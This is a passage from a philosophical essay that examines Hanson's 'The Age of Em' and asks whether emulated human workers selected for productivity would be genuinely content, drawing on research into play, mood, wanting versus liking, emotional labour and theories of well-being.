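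Hanson argues that play can't be a mere luxury, because young animals spend an estimated 2 to 15% of their daily calories on it and it can get them killed. The researcher Harcourt watched southern sea lions attack 102 seal pups. Of the 26 pups they killed, 22 had been playing in shallow pools just before and seemed not to have noticed other animals fleeing. Evolution would have removed play unless it brought large benefits. Biologists don't agree on what those are, but the candidates include practising skills, discovering new ways to do things and building trust. Hanson expects all of these to matter to ems.

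The seal figures are less striking than they look, because they don't show how much time the pups spent playing. If pups in the pools were playing 85% of the time, playing would not have made them any more likely to die. The calories are better evidence that play has a downside.

Copying also leaves a gap in Hanson's argument. If play is useful mainly because it teaches, a trainee needs it but her spurs may not. An employer could let one trainee play for years, then make a million copies of her that never play. According to the passage on animals that Hanson quotes, many groups have reduced or lost play as they evolved, so competition doesn't always preserve it. Play that builds trust within a team is more likely to survive, especially if the team stays together.

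Hanson limits both answers to the early em era, and says he can't offer much assurance about anything in the indefinite future. This limit leaves out a great deal, because he expects the em economy to double every few weeks and the whole era to last a year or two. If the number of ems doubled every month for two years, only about one in 4,000 of all the hours ems lived would fall in the first year. Features that survived the first year but not the second would be missing from nearly all of those hours.

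### Can good feelings motivate as well as bad ones?

The philosopher David Pearce offers a more hopeful view of adjustable moods. According to *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce’s Abolitionist Project*, he wants to use biotechnology to replace suffering in all sentient life with "information-sensitive gradients of well-being". A creature changed this way would still feel better or worse depending on what happened to it, but even its worse moments would be pleasant. If it touched a hot stove, it might go from delighted to merely content, and it would pull its hand away to feel delighted again.

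Employers could change workers' mood without changing their choices only if motivation depends on the differences between feelings rather than on how good they are overall. Someone who chooses whichever option feels best will make the same choice if every option feels better by the same amount.

In the earlier example about punishment, the worker tries hard only if success leaves her at least 25 units better off than failure. When she tries hard, she succeeds 80% of the time, but the effort makes her 10 units worse off. Suppose she is an em, and her employer can now create the difference between success and failure by setting her feelings, measured in the same units.

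| How the employer motivates her | Feeling after success | Feeling after failure | Average, after subtracting effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain for failure | 0 | −25 | −15 |
| Pleasure for success | +25 | 0 | +10 |
| Pleasure either way, but more for success | +35 | +10 | +20 |

She works equally hard in all three cases. If the tweaks cost the same to run, they are equally profitable, so productivity does not determine whether she has a good day or a terrible one.

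If an emulated worker is free to leave, her employer has a reason to prefer that she feel pleasure rather than pain, since he would otherwise have to pay her extra to put up with the pain. An employer who owns her has no such reason, but he has no reason to prefer pain either, so a law or custom favouring pleasant feelings would cost him nothing.

Evidence from ordinary people gives this idea some support. People differ a good deal in their usual mood, and cheerful people still take their hands off hot stoves and care about doing their jobs well. If anything, contentment has a weak positive correlation with performance. A mind can clearly work well with its usual mood at the top of the human range, but it is less certain whether it could work equally well without any bad feelings.

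### Reasons to think pain works better

The best reason to doubt Pearce comes from evolution. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that an animal can lose its chances of reproducing much faster than it can gain new ones. A few moments in a fire can kill or permanently injure it. No single meal matters as much, since starving takes weeks, and a minute of mating produces only a small fraction of a child on average. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the greatest pleasures.

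If so, pain may be the strongest motivator that an em inherits from its original. Shulman and Bostrom think that engineered minds could have pleasures as powerful as the worst torments, but that such changes may be easier in minds designed from scratch than in biological humans. An em falls between the two. Its brain could be changed without surgery, but it would still be a copy of one that evolved to avoid dangers such as fire. Hanson assumes that brains remain poorly understood. This makes strange new minds less likely, but it might also leave employers able to use an em's inherited capacity for pain and unable to build Pearce's alternative.

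Few jobs need intense pain, though. An accountant can check figures carefully without fearing anything as painful as a burn. Such pain might be more useful to an employer where a moment's inattention could be disastrous, as in a power station, but even there it could make the operator panic.

Milder signals may also be too easy to ignore. Paul Brand, a surgeon, worked with leprosy patients who injured themselves because they had lost feeling in their hands and feet. His team gave some of them sensors that warned of dangerous pressure with lights or sounds, but the patients often ignored the warnings. When the team tried electric shocks instead, patients would turn off the device before doing something that might trigger a shock. This suggests that a warning has to feel bad to be effective. However, Pearce's creature would feel a loss of pleasure, which is different from seeing a light. An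 em might also be unable to turn the signal off.

A contented worker might also accept a small loss of pleasure. If her mood is usually at 9 and can't go above 10, success can raise it by only 1 point, but failure can lower it much more. If she spent 95% of her time at 9 and the other 5% at 4, her average would be 8.75, and she would have a 5-point difference to motivate her.

Learning might not require dissatisfaction. Dissatisfaction helped the agents in the simulations by Dubey and colleagues, but they explored because empty squares felt worse than what they expected from squares they hadn't tried. If someone had raised all their feelings and expectations by the same amount, the agents should have explored just as much.

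A spur that ends when its task is done has a reason to work slowly if it enjoys every minute, and to hurry if it is miserable. An employer could avoid slow work by making the pleasure depend on progress, or by promising a pleasant retirement to spurs that finish on time. Otherwise, this is one case where raising every feeling by the same amount would change how an em behaved.

This suggests that raising workers' average mood might sometimes reduce output a little, at least if the method is crude, but it doesn't show that productive work needs a low average mood. Today's drugs can be crude in this way. Some people on antidepressants say that their good feelings have dulled along with their bad ones, and the same effect in emulated workers would leave an employer with smaller differences in mood to motivate them with.

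### Who would choose the level?

If making an em happier doesn't reduce its earnings, almost any preference for happy ems could be enough for employers to do it. If it reduces them slightly, the outcome depends on how much margin competition leaves between earnings and running costs. Suppose an em costs 100 a day to run, and a tweak that makes it happier reduces its output by 1%. An em that earned 110 would now earn 108.9 and still easily cover its costs. One that earned 101 would now earn 99.99, slightly less than it costs to run.

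A law would help by making every employer accept the same 1% loss, so that none would gain an advantage by making its workers miserable. Such a law might also be easier to enforce than today's rules about stress at work. Hanson expects ems to be able to read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states, so an inspector copied from the same original as a worker might be able to feel some of what the worker felt. The law would still have to apply everywhere with enough hardware to run ems, including places whose governments wanted the business.

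Ems who controlled their own moods might not need a law. But an em that set itself to constant bliss would feel just as good whether or not it worked, so it might stop working and soon be unable to pay for its hardware. It would do better to raise all its feelings and keep the differences between them. Clans could find suitable settings, since any member's results would be a good guide for the others.

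Bostrom thinks it would be very valuable for someone to be able to intervene if the em economy went badly. He also suggests a way out for ems whose lives became permanently worse than not existing. Hanson expects ems usually to have the right to end their own lives. That right would offer little protection from an employer who controlled their minds, because it might be cheaper to remove a worker's wish to leave than her reasons for leaving.

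### What competition might remove

Bostrom had made a broader version of his argument in a 2004 paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*. People value humour, love, music, games and much else that may have survived because it helped our ancestors reproduce. He argued that if these things stopped being useful, beings who kept them could lose out to beings who spent all their time and resources on competing. He thought preventing this might take global coordination, because anyone who stopped competing while others continued would be overtaken.

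Hanson and Bostrom largely agree that competition tends to remove habits that use a lot of resources and bring no benefit, but they disagree about how many of the things we value are like that. Play takes time, so it would last only if it kept bringing enough benefit to justify that time. A pleasant mood might escape this pressure if, as Pearce's idea suggests, it requires no more resources than an unpleasant one. But a trait that competition neither favours nor opposes can also change by accident. A tweak that made an em slightly faster could also lower its mood, and employers who measured only speed would adopt it.

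Competition could even remove feelings. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that pleasure and pain may not be the best way to motivate a complex artificial mind. Such a mind might instead calculate how well each possible outcome meets an explicit goal, much as a chess program can avoid losing its queen, presumably without feeling anything about it. He thinks this is most likely with artificial intelligence designed from scratch. But he thinks ems could reach the same point through a long series of modifications, each making them more efficient and less like the people they came from, and the resulting workers might not be conscious at all.

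Alexander suspects that heavily tweaked ems would already be close to this, and isn't sure what it would mean for them to be conscious. Hanson replies that he can't see workers who don't think being the most productive in the early em era. Work that requires noticing things nobody asked about probably needs thought, but nobody knows whether it also needs feelings.

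## Would contentment show that these lives are good?

Even if ems can feel, employers would select them mainly by outward behavior, such as agreeing to be copied, smiling at clients and asking for very little. A contented em would do all of this, but so might one that clings to life without enjoying it, hides its feelings or has learned not to hope for more.

### Wanting to live

Hanson expected selection for love of life long before he wrote his book. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines a contract lawyer who is an upload, his word at the time for an em. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. If she doesn't mind whether she has a double, she might agree as long as she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, even if it started in debt for its hardware. Lawyers who reason this way keep agreeing until wages fall to the lowest level that any of them would accept, and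 copies of the lawyer who accepts that wage fill the market. Hanson concludes that selection would favour capable people "who value life even when life is hard". Investors would speed this up by looking for people with the most extreme and pliable values.

Stuart Armstrong, who researched the future of AI at Oxford, worried that selection would favour ems who loved life whether or not they were happy, and that many of them would die. If pay covers running costs only on average, an em with no savings can't pay for its hardware after a bad month. In an online exchange with Hanson, Armstrong said he would prefer better future lives to more of them, and would gladly accept a future with nobody like himself in it to avoid the one with these ems.

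Hanson replied that Armstrong seemed to think most humans and animals in history had lives not worth living. He also argued that frequent endings needn't involve much terror, because the terror depends on how ems think about endings. When someone asked him to compare the em world with life now, he said it would add trillions of lives worth living to the human lives that would exist anyway, and that this "sounds good to me".

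But Armstrong can accept that a medieval peasant's life was worth living and still doubt that an em's would be, because nobody chose the peasant for her attachment to life. In *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson says that short-lived copies won't see their endings as deaths, because the more comfortable view "helps them get along". That is a reason to expect ems to hold the view even if it is false.

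Suppose 99% of people would decide whether to be copied by asking how the copy's life would feel, and 1% would agree to anything that kept them in existence. If em life were pleasant enough for 60% of the first group to agree, the second group would make up fewer than 2 in every 100 volunteers. If em life were so grim that only one in 1,000 of the first group agreed, the second group would make up about 91 in every 100. Volunteering is therefore good evidence of a pleasant life when em life is pleasant, but almost worthless as evidence when it is grim, because most of the volunteers would have agreed regardless.

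### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues have found that wanting something and liking it depend on partly separate brain systems. Much of their evidence comes from rats' facial reactions. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes.

In an experiment published in 1989, Berridge and colleagues removed nearly all the dopamine from part of the brain in rats. The rats stopped eating and would have starved with food in front of them, but they still licked their lips when someone put sugar in their mouths. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein produced the opposite result. Electrically stimulating the hypothalamus made rats eat eagerly, but their faces showed no more pleasure than before.

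Animals can even come to want something that hurts. In 2020 Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge gave rats access to a metal rod that delivered an electric shock, and used laser light to stimulate part of the rats' amygdala when they came near the rod. Some rats kept returning to touch the rod, and climbed over a barrier to reach it.

So an em could in principle want another year of life and enjoy none of it. But it took brain damage, electrodes or lasers to separate wanting from liking this completely. In healthy people they usually go together, although some addicts crave drugs they say they no longer enjoy. Berridge also uses "wanting" to mean something narrower than a considered choice, like the sudden pull a rat feels towards the rod when it sees it. A lawyer can take a week to decide whether she wants a copy. The experiments therefore weaken the inference from "chooses to go on" to "is happy",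 but don't defeat it. It might fail if an employer could set mood directly, and raised an em's desire to live without raising its enjoyment.

### The right to stop

Even if ems usually have a right to suicide, as *The Age of Em* predicts, an em that is still running does not necessarily find its life worth living.

The inference is weak even for humans. In *Is Life Worth Living?*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, William Eliot and Hanson discuss why people who think existence is bad carry on anyway. Eliot compares life to a boat that is harder to get off once you are on it. A reader quoted on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten argues that evolution made people care about survival even under great duress. By the time someone is suicidal, their happiness has probably been far below zero for a long time.

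A translator who joined Armstrong and Hanson's exchange had a sweet husband, a lovely cat and no wish to die, but couldn't tell whether the good in 56 years of life had outweighed the bad. If someone had proposed creating another person to live the same life, the translator would have replied, "Why on earth would you want to do that?" So willingness to be copied, the test in Hanson's 1994 essay, is probably better evidence that a life is good than willingness to go on living, because it depends less on the survival instinct.

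Selection would also make suicide rates hard to interpret. If 5% of one lawyer's copies chose to stop each year and 0.1% of another's did, employers would prefer to copy the second lawyer. Her copies might be happier, or just more afraid of ending.

The right would do little for a spur, which has only an hour to live. Other ems might need help to use it, since someone else may control their hardware. In *Novel beings and assisted nonexistence*, Black considers how the assisted-dying laws of three jurisdictions might fit new kinds of beings that need or want such help. The right would be valuable to an em in unbearable conditions, and its clan could learn a lot from members who used it. But an em that never uses the right may still be unhappy.

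### Faking it

Hanson expects ems to flatter their bosses more, and criticise them less, than people do today. In his 1994 essay, he suggested that uploads might have more conscious control over their faces, which would make deception harder to spot. An employer who wanted cheerful workers might therefore get workers who are good at acting cheerful.

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild studied a human version of this in *The Managed Heart* (1983), which covers flight attendants and other workers whose jobs require them to show certain feelings. She called such work emotional labour. A flight attendant with a rude passenger can keep smiling while she is angry, which is surface acting. She can also tell herself that he is frightened of flying until she feels sorry for him, which is deep acting.

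Hülsheger and Schewe (2011) pooled 95 studies of emotional labour. Surface acting, or faking an emotion, correlated at 0.39 to 0.48 with signs of poor well-being, such as exhaustion, and slightly negatively with performance. Deep acting, or trying to feel the emotion, was only weakly related to poor well-being and went with more satisfied customers. Some of the link between faking and exhaustion may exist because unhappy people have more to hide. Still, an employer who kept workers for years would have some reason to prefer those whose smiles were sincere, though a spur could probably fake a smile for an hour without much loss of performance.

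Selecting for displayed cheer would probably still raise real cheer. Suppose displayed cheer is real mood plus acting skill, the two are unrelated, and people differ twice as much in acting skill as in mood. Workers 3 SD above average in displayed cheer would be about 2.7 SD above average in acting skill and 1.3 SD above average in mood. They would be happier than most people, though much less happy than they looked. The gain in mood would disappear only if good actors were much gloomier than bad ones, with acting skill and mood correlated at −0.5.

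Human owners would rarely see their workers' faces. Commenting on a post by Caplan (2016), Peter McCluskey estimated that an owner who checked on ems once a day would see them only once every three or four years of the ems' lives. Em managers would have to do most of the watching, and they might recognise feigned contentment because they had feigned it themselves.

Asking ems how they feel might not help much. Hanson expects them to agree to occasional simulations that they can't tell from reality, and to be especially loyal in unusual situations because they suspect a test. If a stranger asked an em about its boss, the em would have good reason to praise him.

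Another of Hanson's ideas might avoid this problem. He describes a "safe", a sealed computer that takes in two spurs and lets out only a single yes-or-no answer. A worker and an inspector could each send in a spur, and the worker's spur could talk freely because only the inspector's verdict would come out. The inspector would have to combine verdicts on many workers before publishing anything, or the employer would know whom to punish for a "no".

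### Modest desires

The economist Amartya Sen argues that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time often lower their desires to what seems feasible. This makes their lives bearable but their satisfaction a misleading measure of how they are doing. He cites a survey done near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows were an especially deprived group, but only 2.5% of them said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with nearly half of the widowers.

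Sen's argument applies most clearly to ems that wanted more at first and gave up, and less clearly to those that employers chose because they never wanted much. A clerk might always have been happy with a small flat, a steady job and an evening's fishing. Nobody wore him down, and it would be condescending to tell him that his contentment doesn't count. If a copy of him can have virtual equivalents of these things, Sen's objection has little force.

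The original's contentment is no evidence about the life of a copy that gets only the job, because he was content with a modest life that included the evenings. His contentment would be better evidence if he had tried the em's conditions, or something close to them, before agreeing to the scan.

Employers would also have trouble telling the clerk apart from a woman who asks for little because her family punished her whenever she asked for more. Employers who selected for modest desires would copy both, and Sen's argument would apply to the woman's copies from the moment they woke. Her deprivation happened before the scan, so employers could not find it in the ems' own history.

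### If the contentment is real

Hanson wants critics to look at em lives from the ems' point of view before disowning them as descendants. In a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 18*, he admits that he can't confidently say that people who still disown them are wrong. Caplan thinks most people would still disown them. On Econlib, he argues that parents whose child was destined for a subsistence wage would not feel better if they learned how common that fate has been in history.

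The parents might worry that the child will be unhappy, or that it will miss out on things that matter even if it is happy. Philosophers disagree about whether the second worry makes sense. According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. On desire accounts, it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. On objective-list accounts, some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, make a life better at least in part independently of how the person feels about them. The table applies these accounts to three ems.

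| Em | Hedonism | Desire accounts | Objective lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer who enjoys her work and has close friends | Good | Good | Good |
| A lawyer who is miserable but wants above all to keep living and working | Bad | Mostly good | Mixed |
| A spur that enjoys its hour and wants only to finish the task | Good but very short | Good | Good in few respects |

If hedonism is right, real contentment would show that these lives are good, provided it is a good mood and not just a favourable opinion of one's life. On desire accounts, even Armstrong's unhappy, life-loving ems would be doing fairly well for as long as they kept running, but death would frustrate their strongest desire, which is to go on living.

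Desire accounts can also seem to make a good life too easy to achieve. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a digital mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist. Some philosophers therefore count only desires that a person endorses on reflection, or exclude unreasonable ones, such as an obsessive desire to count blades of grass. These restrictions would exclude few of an em's desires, since wanting to write a good contract and be with friends is ordinary and reasonable.

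A contented em could most easily have a poor life by the standards of an objective list, though not because its world is virtual. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that most people would refuse to plug into a machine that gave them convincing but false experiences of friendship and success. An em's colleagues would be real even if its office were an illusion. Hanson expects convincing artificial characters to be too expensive to run, so an em's friends would have to be other ems.

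A spur has very little time for friendship or learning. Shulman and Bostrom cite an account on which an achievement is more valuable the more it exercises practical reason, and an hour spent checking someone else's contract doesn't exercise it much. They also suggest that dying young may be a serious deprivation for someone who could have lived long, and a spur might live for centuries if someone paid to keep it running.

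Whether these are real losses depends on whether the spur is a short stretch of its maker's life or a separate person. If it is part of its maker's life, an hour of checking contracts is no worse than an hour of dull work in anyone else's life. If it is a separate person, its whole life lasts an hour, and the friends and earlier successes it remembers are someone else's. The spur's mood doesn't help to decide between these views.

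### Where is zero?

Hanson's favourable verdict on the em world depends on counting lives worth living, so it needs a neutral point, the level at which a life is neither better nor worse for someone than not existing. Nobody knows where this point falls on the scales researchers use. A survey of poor households in Africa by the research group IDinsight put it at 0.56 out of 10, and a British study put it at 2. The Kenyan villagers whom IDinsight surveyed rated their own lives at about 2, which is well above the neutral point by IDinsight's estimate but roughly at it by the British one.

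With trillions of lives, a small difference in the neutral point can change whether the total is positive or negative. If ems rated their lives 4 on average and the neutral point were 2, each em would add two points to the total. If the neutral point were 5, the middle of the scale, each em would subtract one point, so every additional copy would make the world worse.

Measuring mood instead doesn't remove the problem. The people living on Calcutta's pavements were satisfied with their lives overall but reported more unpleasant feelings than pleasant ones, so they could be above zero by one measure and below it by the other. One would also have to decide how many hours of mild enjoyment make up for an hour of dread. An em's choices can't show where the neutral point is either, if the survival instinct makes people want to keep living even when their lives are well below it.

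The uncertainty matters much less if ems are very happy, because workers who rated their lives 8 would be above any of these lines. Hanson's ambitious claim, that selection makes workers happier than most people, would therefore support his verdict much better than the modest claim that hard work doesn't spoil a life.

### Would it be wrong to copy people who enjoy serving?

Matt Cederholm, another reader of Caplan's post, asked why nobody would make ems by copying people who enjoy servitude, since "Surely, such people exist." He thought this would give humans servants without the moral problem of a slave race. Someone replied that slavery means involuntary servitude, so nobody can enjoy it. But the arrangement could still be wrong even if it doesn't meet that definition of slavery.

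Philosophers have debated a similar question about artificial minds designed to want to serve. Steve Petersen argued in *Designing People to Serve* (2012) that designing such minds can be permissible, even if they are people. He reasoned that everyone's desires come from causes they didn't choose, and that a servant who loves serving can have a fulfilling life.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued in 2020 that makers can wrong a mind even if it is content. They imagine a conscious probe whose makers design it to be delighted to burn up in the sun at the end of a short scientific mission. They think its makers would wrong it by giving it too little regard for its own life, and that a mind with the moral status of a human should be able to appreciate its own worth and explore other values. In *Against Willing Servitude* (2025), Adam Bales argues that designing AI systems with moral status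 to be willing servants would violate their autonomy.

These objections apply to designers, but nobody designs the desires of a newly scanned em. As Hanson told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, ems inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code" that evolution gave humans. If a devoted butler agrees to be scanned and his copies go on enjoying the work, nobody has made him devoted, just as nobody wrongs him by hiring him today.

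Repeated selection weakens this defence. Suppose an employer trains 10,000 versions of the butler, keeps the one least interested in anything but his duties, and repeats the process twenty times. The employer has then shaped the butler's desires almost as surely as the makers of the probe shaped its desires, even though no one wrote his mind directly. Tweaks that increased his devotion would raise the same objection more directly.

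The employer's power over the butler may matter as much as the origin of his desires. Anthropic acknowledged in its January 2026 constitution for its AI model Claude that Claude doesn't consent or quit as a human can and isn't paid, and that this could be a serious ethical concern if Claude's interests matter morally. An em could do better on all three points, since the original can agree to the scan, and the em can earn a wage and retire to a slow life if it has savings. Caplan's ems would lack these protections. He suggests that owners could run dozens of copies under life-or-death incentives to find out how much a worker can do, and then threaten all the others with horrible pain if they fall short. This doesn't trouble Caplan because he doubts that ems would be conscious. If they are conscious, a worker's fondness for the job would hardly excuse this treatment.

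Even a free em's willingness to work would be stronger evidence of a good life if the em had tried something else. A clan could pay for one copy of the butler to spend a year away from work, with new people and no duties, and then ask whether he wanted to go back. At a running cost of 100 a day, the year would cost 36,500, or about 0.04 for each member of a clan of a million. If he didn't want to go back, the clan would have a reason to stop agreeing to new copies.
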